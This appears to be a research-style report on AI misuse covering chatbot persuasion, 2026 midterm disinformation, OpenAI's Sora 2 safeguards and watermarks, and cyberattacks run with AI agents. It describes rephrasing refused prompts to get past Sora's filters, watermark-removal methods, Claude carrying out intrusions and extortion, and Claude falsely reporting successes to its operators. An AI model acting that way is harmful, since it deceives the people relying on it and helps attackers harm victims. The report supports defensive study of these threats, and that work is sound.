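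These effects are large for political persuasion, but an operator would struggle to reproduce them. Participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention. A fake account has to find someone willing to talk, and the other side's supporters may answer in the same thread. People who follow a partisan Telegram channel mostly agree with it already. A shift in a survey answer also may not last until election day or change a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

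If a conversation with a chatbot changed the votes of 2 people in 100, which would be a large effect, an operation that drew 5,000 voters into such conversations would gain 100 votes. This could decide a local race but would be negligible in a statewide election with 5 million voters. Unless the operator can automate conversations at a very large scale, their number matters far more than the chatbot's skill.

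### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterms of November 3, 2026 were a field test of AI in campaigning, but without a control group. Campaigns used AI openly and heavily. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Most were ordinary political advertisements, not covert operations, but many did not disclose their use of AI.

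The advertisements seem to have achieved little. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that they did not sway voters and that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use them. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the elections as a whole, but quoted experts who feared that the real damage was deeper division and less trust. Election results cannot rule out smaller effects, and no one has measured whether Talarico might have won by more without the fakes.

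A false claim from one foreign operation spread in a new way, through chatbots' answers. On October 20 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group with a history of fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day before X suspended the account. The next morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. News organisations had not yet published a rebuttal, so the chatbots found little except the false claim. The group may not have planned this, but the chatbots gave its story more authority than an unknown account on X could.

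Estimates of how many people get election information from AI depend on what the survey asks. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot for information about the election. But Xinhua reported a survey of voters by political consultants in which about two in five had received election details from an AI summary in search results. People see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

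The chatbots mostly did better than they had with the Talarico video. Bode and Groome report that answers to practical questions, such as when and where to vote, were correct about 92% to 95% of the time, but less often in Spanish. Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracies in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute. They had plenty of reliable reporting on those conspiracies to draw on, but an accusation fabricated only a few hours earlier is harder for them to judge.

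### Is the supply of propaganda the problem?

Sceptics had expected an outcome like that of the midterms. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that false content was already plentiful before generative AI, and that its audience was small because most people do not want it. The minority with strong views who seek it out already have more than they can read. They thought better writing would change little, since people rarely believe false stories because they are well written. Personalised messages would still have to reach the right person and compete for attention.

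In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from the 2024 elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some candidates had used AI to translate their speeches, for example. For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that someone could have made similarly misleading content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or mislabelling an old photograph. Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns, but US intelligence agencies have found no evidence that a foreign adversary successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026).

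Speaking for OpenAI in 2024, Nimmo likewise said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI could increase output and improve translation but did not solve the problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues reply in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Science, 2026) that AI could soon help with distribution as well. They describe groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and coordinate without posting identical text. The agents could join real communities, see which messages work and adjust. People often judge what is normal or popular by what those around them seem to think, so hundreds of apparently independent accounts could make a fringe view look widely shared. This would work even on people who never look for propaganda, whom the argument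 about weak demand does not cover.

Autonomous influence campaigns are still largely a forecast. The network Anthropic reported in 2025 had persistent identities and let a model choose when to engage, but people ran it and it had only about 100 accounts. Anthropic later tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a more advanced model, could run influence campaigns with less help. hugobowne's *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that the model outperformed its predecessors but needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. A version with full safety training refused both test scenarios from the start.

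The evidence so far favours the sceptics on text that people have to choose to read. DCWeekly doubled its output with no sign of a matching rise in influence, and the widest-reaching operations of 2026 succeeded by using schools, newspapers and unwitting employees. But Linvill's view of the Iranian articles suggests that AI can already help modestly with distribution, by making a stranger's work good enough for an editor to accept. The sceptics' case is weakest for conversation, where the experiments found larger effects than for written messages and software could take over the slow work of talking to people one at a time.

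### What companies can and cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic respond to influence operations by finding the accounts, banning them and publishing what they learned. A single request rarely shows that a user is running such an operation. A student, a campaign volunteer and a propagandist could all ask for a political comment in good English, and a filter strict enough to stop the propagandist would block the other two. Bode and Groome write that election officials could also benefit from chatbots, for example by quickly producing information for their districts. The companies therefore look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic combines automated analysis of large numbers of chats with classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers for signs of harm.

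A company that hosts the model has evidence that social media platforms do not have. OpenAI could read Dark Clark's discussions of wages because the operators had asked ChatGPT to write them up. It could then expose a think tank whose articles were mostly written by people. Publishing the findings also lets others act. The Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented Iranian journalists, and it took down their author pages after OpenAI's report.

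But detection can be slow. The Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators of both Russian fronts got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A banned operator can also open a new account or go elsewhere. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had it edit status reports on a much larger set of operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites the company's report on a Chinese operator as an example of activity that is not limited to one AI model.

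AI companies cannot monitor or ban an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Such models are capable enough for influence operations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a small open-weight model with extra training became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading commercial models. The published cases therefore overrepresent operators who were careless or who did not mind using an American company's service. No one knows what share of all operations the published cases make up, so a rise or fall in their number is weak evidence of a change in the total.

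Finding the rest depends on social media platforms, which can detect accounts acting together whichever model wrote their posts, and on editors who check that new contributors exist. US government offices once helped by exchanging information with companies about foreign operations, but Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had all cut the offices that did this work. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said before the midterms that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening.

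## Sora 2: a realistic video generator released as a social app

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written description into a realistic video with matching sound, along with a free social app for sharing the videos. Most of the operations described so far used AI to write text, which is easier to dismiss as somebody's claim than a video that looks like proof. OpenAI relied largely on labels to show viewers that the videos were AI-generated, and within about a week several websites offered to remove the labels.

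### A late entry into AI video

The Sora app resembled TikTok, with an endless feed of short clips, all made by AI. Users typed a description and got a 10-second video. Those who recorded themselves to verify their identity could also appear in videos and let friends use their likeness, a feature called cameos and later renamed characters. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was not trying to maximise time spent in the feed, and that its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as a bid for the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Meta.

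OpenAI was behind in video. Its first Sora model made silent videos, while Google's Veo 3 had produced sound since May 2025. Maginative's *OpenAI launches Sora 2* reports that Google had recently cut Veo's prices and added a vertical format for phones, and that two smaller companies, Runway and Luma, were improving their video models. Willison (2025) guessed that OpenAI hoped to repeat its success of March 2025, when 100 million people signed up for ChatGPT in a week to make pictures of themselves and their friends.

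Bill Peebles, who headed Sora, announced that the app had reached 1 million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*. The app was available only by invitation, and only in the United States and Canada. Storyboard18 reported a lower estimate from the research firm Appfigures, which counted 627,000 downloads in the first seven days, compared with 606,000 for ChatGPT's iPhone app.

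### Safeguards at launch

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes two rounds of filtering. Classifiers first checked each request and blocked those that broke OpenAI's rules. Other models then checked the frames and speech of the finished video. OpenAI tested this second round on videos made from thousands of prompts designed to break the rules. The filters stopped 95.1% of violent and gory videos, 95.5% of videos containing banned political persuasion and 99.7% of self-harm videos. They also stopped some acceptable videos, including 5.4% of those in the self-harm test.

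Sora was also supposed to refuse to depict anyone, including public figures, who had not consented through the cameo feature. Users could not upload photos of people. Those who lent their likeness could later withdraw permission or delete any video that included them. OpenAI was less protective of copyrighted characters. The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2* (2025) reports that Sora could use them unless their owners opted out.

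OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that classifiers have trouble with some deceptive content because it depends on context. The same clip of an election official tearing up ballots could appear in a comedy or a hoax. OpenAI therefore tried to show where each video came from. It put a small moving logo on downloaded videos as a visible watermark and added C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin, to each file. Its staff also had internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

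### NewsGuard's test of false claims

Two weeks after the launch, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested whether Sora would turn such claims into videos. Its analysts took the 20 most recent claims in its database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora was supposed to refuse those (Rubinson and Chomnalez, *OpenAI’s Sora*, 2025). If Sora rejected a request, they rephrased it up to twice, for example by changing "ICE agent" to "immigration official."

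Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts. It made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations, including three about election fraud in Moldova. For no obvious reason, it refused the other four claims, such as one about a South Korean study linking COVID-19 vaccines to cancer.

The limits on public figures worked better. Sora blocked requests for Donald Trump and Elon Musk even when the analysts described the men without naming them. On October 10, a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a lookalike of Volodymyr Zelensky, but the same request failed a few days later.

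With a sample of only 20, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, even if these claims were typical. The result does not contradict OpenAI's much higher blocking rates, because the system card reports no test of fabricated news. It confirms that filters built to recognise violence or nudity offer little protection against ordinary-looking footage of events that never happened.

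### Removed and ignored watermarks

By October 7, at least half a dozen websites offered to remove Sora's visible watermark. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reports that three of them removed it within seconds. The free tool that NewsGuard tried took about four minutes and left a slight blur. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that other tools could defeat the metadata by altering a video's hue and brightness.

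OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised a visible watermark on all outputs at launch and C2PA metadata in every video. But according to a user's post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, subscribers paying $200 a month could download videos without the visible watermark. The user also tested some files and disputed the metadata claim. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* promised visible watermarks only on "many outputs."

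Some videos fooled people even though they still had the watermark. NewsGuard found three Sora clips that users shared as proof that police had detained and pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters in early October. The clips drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers seemed to believe them.

People also used Sora for abuse that did not depend on deception. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on X and TikTok devoted to such clips, including one account that had posted dozens since mid-October. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) cites a civil rights group that documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos.

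### How C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks work

C2PA is a standard written by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. To follow the standard, a video generator labels a file in three steps, and the viewer's software then checks the label.

1. The generator calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the video.
2. It writes the hash into a record that also names the tool that made the video.
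3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the developer holds, and attaches the record to the file.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and uses the developer's public certificate to check the signature. If both match, the record is genuine and nobody has changed the video since.

The record is attached to the picture but is not part of it. Social media platforms usually compress an uploaded video into a new file, which loses the record unless the platform deliberately preserves it. Screen recording loses it too. Cropping changes the picture, so even if the old record survives, its hash no longer matches. Videos from tools that do not follow the standard have no record to begin with, and neither do most genuine phone videos, so a missing record does not show whether a video is real or generated.

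An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. In a simple version, the generator makes half the pixels slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, in a secret pattern. The detector subtracts the average brightness of the second group from that of the first. In an unmarked picture, the two averages are almost equal.

Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and chance alone typically produces a difference of 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A watermark that produces a difference of 1 is easy to detect because it is ten times the chance level. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its pixels, chance differences double to 0.2, and the watermark is only five times as large. Compression does more damage because it discards details that people cannot see, and an invisible watermark is made of such details. If compression removes four-fifths of the watermark, the difference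 falls to 0.2, which is no larger than chance in the cropped picture.

Cropping also shifts the pattern, so the detector has to work out which part of the picture is left. Developers can make a watermark sturdier by repeating or strengthening it, but a strong enough mark becomes visible. A detector recognises only the patterns it was built for, so it misses videos from other companies' tools.

OpenAI's launch documents for Sora do not mention a watermark of this kind. OpenAI's internal search tools could still identify a video without its metadata by comparing it with what Sora had produced, but the public could not use them. Chatbots were a poor substitute, since in a later NewsGuard test Grok failed to identify 95% of Sora videos as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*.

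### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a format that software can read, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems launched on or after that date. An amendment in force since July 27 gave developers of older systems until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

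Since August 2, Article 50 has also required people and organisations that use these systems to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that such rules improve transparency but cannot by themselves deal with foreign interference or political division.

In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code that recommends ways to comply. According to the law firm PLMJ, these include signed metadata and an invisible watermark that is hard to remove. The code treats searchable records of past output as a supplement, not sufficient on their own. A watermark may survive re-encoding that removes the metadata, so it makes sense to use both. But neither helps if a tool's developer ignores the law. The deadline for older systems passed only this week,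 so it is too early for evidence of how well the duty works.

### Tighter rules, falling use and closure

OpenAI tightened some of its rules soon after the launch. Its ban on depicting public figures had not prevented deepfakes of living and dead celebrities. After criticism, it required express consent for celebrity likenesses and voices. It also added filters for copyrighted characters, but 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* found them easy to get around. Later it loosened another rule and let users upload photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone in them had consented.

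MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) attributes the app's declining popularity partly to the tighter rules. If so, OpenAI lost users by limiting misuse, though the novelty was probably wearing off anyway. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026.

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it was closing Sora. The decision seems to have been sudden, since TechInformed reports that the company had added features for developers on March 12 and a video editor on March 19. The app and website closed on April 26, and the programming interface was due to follow on September 24.

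OpenAI explained that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora team would concentrate on research for robotics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* relays a fuller account from *The Wall Street Journal*. The app had reached about 1 million users and then fallen to around 500,000. It cost OpenAI roughly $1 million a day, or about $2 for each remaining user, and had launched as a free product. Employees worried about copyright and about the effect of low-quality videos on OpenAI's brand. The company also needed its computing capacity for coding and business products, where Anthropic was a growing threat. A planned $1 billion investment from Disney also fell through.

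None of these accounts lists deceptive videos as a reason for the closure. OpenAI had launched Sora under competitive pressure and closed it to compete in a more profitable market. Google and xAI kept developing video models. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the technology might return. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, reports that OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a start-up making professional film tools, whose founders include Peebles.

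### How much deception Sora added

Most Sora videos were probably harmless. Early users made cartoon characters advertise cryptocurrency, and one of the most popular AI clips of the app's first week showed a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway. Many viewers thought it was real, but the mistake did them little harm. Nobody has published a count of how many Sora videos were deceptive. Even a small share could matter, because the three pepper-spray clips alone reached a very large audience.

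Misleading people did not require Sora either. All 20 claims in NewsGuard's test were circulating before the analysts entered them into Sora. One, that immigration officers had detained a toddler, had spread with a blurry, cropped photo. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that cheap edits could have replaced the deceptive deepfakes of 2024.

Sora made fakes easier to make and more realistic. The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* points out that swapping a face in a video took hours and technical skill a few years earlier. NewsGuard judged Sora's toddler video more convincing than the original photo, but did not test whether more people would believe it. The pepper-spray clips show that Sora videos could mislead people about a particular event, but not how long anyone stayed misled. Evidence that such content changes votes is weak.

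How much risk Sora added also depends on what it is compared with. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that Sora was one of many increasingly realistic generators, and that someone would eventually release one without safeguards. Compared with Veo 3, Sora therefore added little risk, but the two together were a large step beyond earlier tools.

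Farid and Tobac both thought watermarks were still worth using because many people don't bother to remove them. Tobac also wanted social media companies to detect and label AI videos when users upload them. These companies are well placed to do this because they can read a file's metadata before re-encoding removes it, and they can display a more prominent warning than a small logo.

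## Cyberattacks carried out with commercial AI agents

An AI agent is a model that operates software tools. It can run a command and use the result to select its next action. Companies sell agents mainly to programmers. In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in two series of break-ins, one to extort money and one to spy. By November 2026, government agencies in Britain, the United States, Switzerland and Italy were also reporting attacks by AI agents, often with free attack software that anyone could download.

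### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions have four stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which computers and services an organisation runs and where they might be weak. To gain entry, the attacker uses a stolen password or an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw. The first computer reached is seldom the valuable one, so the attacker then moves through the network, collecting more passwords and trying them on other systems. The last stage is theft, when the attacker selects valuable data and copies it.

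Software automated parts of this long before language models. A scanning program could check thousands of computers overnight, but a person still had to read the results, choose a promising lead, try it and work out why it had failed. The skill and time this took limited how many organisations a team could attack at once. An agent can do much of this work itself. In both of Anthropic's 2025 cases, Claude took part in all four stages, although people directed it more closely in the extortion campaign.

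### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped during live break-ins and chose which data to copy. It studied the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Its ransom notes quoted each victim's own figures and mentioned regulations that applied to the victim's industry. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of two or three days. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

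The extortionist had given Claude a written list of preferred methods, which suggests he or she already knew how to break into networks. AI mainly saves skilled criminals labour, and Anthropic thought it let one operator have the impact of a criminal team. The company also found people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic believed this would previously have taken years of training. These amateurs probably gain more from AI than the extortionist did, if their software works.

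Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier to detect similar activity. It took these steps only after the break-ins, which the model's training to refuse harmful requests had not prevented.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions."

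Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few decision points.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Surveyed several organisations at once, with almost no guidance | Which organisations to target |
| Entry | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Whether to go from looking to attacking |
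| Movement | Collected passwords and other credentials, and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence | Which data to take and keep |

In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People contributed between about 1% and 14% of the total time in both examples. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10% to 20% of the effort across the whole campaign.

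These percentages measure shares of the labour rather than control over the attack. The group could have stopped the attack at any of the decision points, and Claude chose none of the targets. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. No person can work that fast, so the speed is good evidence that software was running the attack from moment to moment, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

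Claude also claimed successes it had not achieved. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller now, since models have improved a great deal in the past year. Software can also catch some false claims easily. It can test a password by trying it, though it would have more trouble judging whether a stolen document is important.

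### Complaints about missing evidence

Critics complained that Anthropic published none of the technical evidence that normally accompanies such a report, like the internet addresses the attackers used or traces of their software. Other organisations use these details to search their own records for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders also could not check the 80% to 90% estimate or the attribution to China, and Anthropic did not explain in the report how it had identified the group.

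The report partly answers the first complaint. Anthropic had notified the authorities and industry partners, and had shared information with affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, which security staff use to test their own networks, so there may have been few distinctive files to publish. But private sharing helps only the recipients, and everyone else has to trust Anthropic's account.

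Anthropic had commercial reasons both for and against reporting that its model did the work of a team of hackers, because the report makes the model look capable but also shows that its safeguards failed. Later reports by governments, which don't sell Claude, make the general account more believable, though they do not confirm the details of this campaign.

Anthropic raised the question of why it continued to release such models, and answered that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense." It said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this case. This does not show that defenders gain as much from a release as attackers do. That depends on how quickly each side can use what the model finds.

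### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some had temporarily lost internet-facing services, and in others the attackers had gained a foothold from which their agents could continue.

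The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and guide it through an attack. Their developers originally meant them for authorised security tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models, which they can run without an account that a company could ban, or bought access to hosted models from illegal resellers.

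The framework attracting the most attention was ARTEX. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), it came out in July 2026 as an open-source tool for security testing, and attackers were using it by August. The software-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on October 8, but it continued to spread. A survey of the internet between June 1 and November 24 found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596, about 90%, first appeared after the removal. Researchers and security teams run some of these panels, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

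ARTEX was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI issued a notice about it on November 13 and a broader warning on December 5. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. A Trump administration order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." This time the public received technical evidence, including about 100 internet addresses linked to the attacks.

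The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been or name the victims or culprits. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" automated attacks on federal, state and local government and on critical infrastructure. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, as they had in the espionage campaign.

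Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents, the first in the country, and four of them succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers. Two of those three breached their targets, but the agency reported no major disruption.

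Four of the five reported attempts succeeded, but the actual success rate may be lower than 80%, because victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. In its first notice, two days earlier, the agency had said that every attack it then knew of had succeeded. The agency also counted nearly twice as many freely available AI attack tools online as in October, but this is weak evidence of how often people use them.

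Italy's national response team observed some attacks directly. The Hacker News reports that the agents in these attacks broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, adjusting their actions within seconds and running in parallel without human input.

Together these reports are good evidence that agents now carry out real intrusions in several countries, but they do not show how large the rise is. Britain published no figures, and some of the increase may come from investigators learning to recognise AI-assisted attacks. However, agencies hear only about attacks that victims detect and report.

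### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

The NCSC found that attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. Many organisations had left passwords in published code, set up cloud systems badly or failed to require a login. It said the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to." Agents did the same things as human attackers but worked faster, searched more thoroughly, cost little and learned from failures at once. The agency thought basic security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

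This agrees with the NCSC's earlier forecasts. In a 2025 assessment, the agency expected AI to make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, increasing attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, likewise predicts that attacks will become faster, larger in scale and more efficient, but that attackers' goals will not fundamentally change.

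AI agents can make attacks much more harmful without making them more sophisticated, by letting attackers try more targets. For example, a skilled team that can attack 10 organisations a month and gets into half of them would have five victims. An agent that tried 1,000 organisations in the same month would get into 20, even if it succeeded only 2% of the time. Small organisations are most likely to suffer, because a human team might never have found them worth the effort. The Swiss cases included small and medium-sized companies.

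However, an agent that rapidly tries everything produces a lot of unusual traffic, and Martin reports that the NCSC considers the current frameworks easy to detect. It warned that future ones might be harder to detect. Detection helps only if someone responds in time, which is difficult when an agent needs minutes for what would take a person days. The FBI therefore recommends automatically cancelling stolen credentials and disconnecting affected computers, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

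The judgement that AI adds nothing novel may not last. On December 1, a week after its statement on the rise, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had not planted a flaw in the test network. Although this was a controlled test, it suggests that agents will not always depend on their victims' obvious mistakes. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install urgent fixes within hours.

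### The November outages in the United States

As these warnings appeared, a series of technology failures disrupted services across the United States. Officials attributed most of them to technical problems, so they are not clear evidence of AI attacks. *Cybersecurity Monday*, an investor newsletter (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), traces a flight halt ordered by the Federal Aviation Administration to a router upgrade and reports that an outage at the National Security Agency also happened during an upgrade. Microsoft 365 had a worldwide outage in the same period.

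Skinner reports that the Department of Agriculture disclosed a cybersecurity incident affecting its systems, but the disclosure alone does not establish that the attackers used AI.

The failed upgrades show a risk of defending against cyberattacks. A security fix changes software that other systems depend on, and a mistake can shut down the service the fix was supposed to protect. Nanos and colleagues expect more such outages as organisations hurry to install fixes. *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) adds that businesses will struggle to upgrade ageing systems whose designers did not anticipate today's threats.

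### Attack and defence

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but defenders have better access to their own systems. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, recommends that defenders use AI to check code before deploying it, which lets them fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

Defenders are already finding many more software flaws. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. When Horne spoke on November 3, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

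Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in attacks. The two statements are compatible, because the attacks the NCSC described mostly used exposed passwords and poor settings, not newly discovered flaws. So far, AI seems to have helped defenders find software flaws and attackers find organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

The main difficulty for defenders is that an attacker can use a newly found flaw immediately, while the developer has to write and test a fix, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

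Suppose a company takes 30 days to install a fix. If attackers need 20 days to turn the published fix into an exploit, the company is vulnerable to that exploit for 10 days. If an AI agent cuts that to one day, the company is vulnerable for 29 days. To get back to 10 days, it would have to install the fix within 11 days. Finding flaws faster does not help a company that still installs fixes at the old pace, and it may make things worse by pointing attackers to more flaws.

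In a post covered by The Record, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave," a rush of updates as AI uncovers long-standing flaws in widely used software. If the wave passes, software should be safer because attackers will have fewer flaws to find. But the danger comes before this benefit, and old equipment that can't be updated will remain vulnerable.

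The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also argues that defenders cannot hand over their work to agents as freely as attackers can. The greater harm that a defender's mistake can do helps explain why. An attacker whose agent chooses the wrong method loses a few minutes and tries another, but a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. David Chismon, an author of the NCSC's November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Futurescot reports that, in the longer term, the agency envisages "red" agents that search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain attacks as they happen.

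In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low, partly because they expected defenders to benefit more. The events of autumn 2026 weaken that judgement but do not overturn it. Attackers have gained more quickly than Kapoor and colleagues expected, but mostly against organisations that could have protected themselves with existing methods. These organisations could also run the same kind of tool as the attackers on their own networks, as the FBI now recommends, and correct a bad setting the same day without waiting for a fix from a software company.

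Even a careful organisation can do little about a newly discovered software flaw until a fix exists, so it matters who gets a capable model first. Giving developers early access lets them repair their products before attackers can use the same model to search for flaws. This was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing in 2026. The head start must also be long enough for customers to install the fixes.

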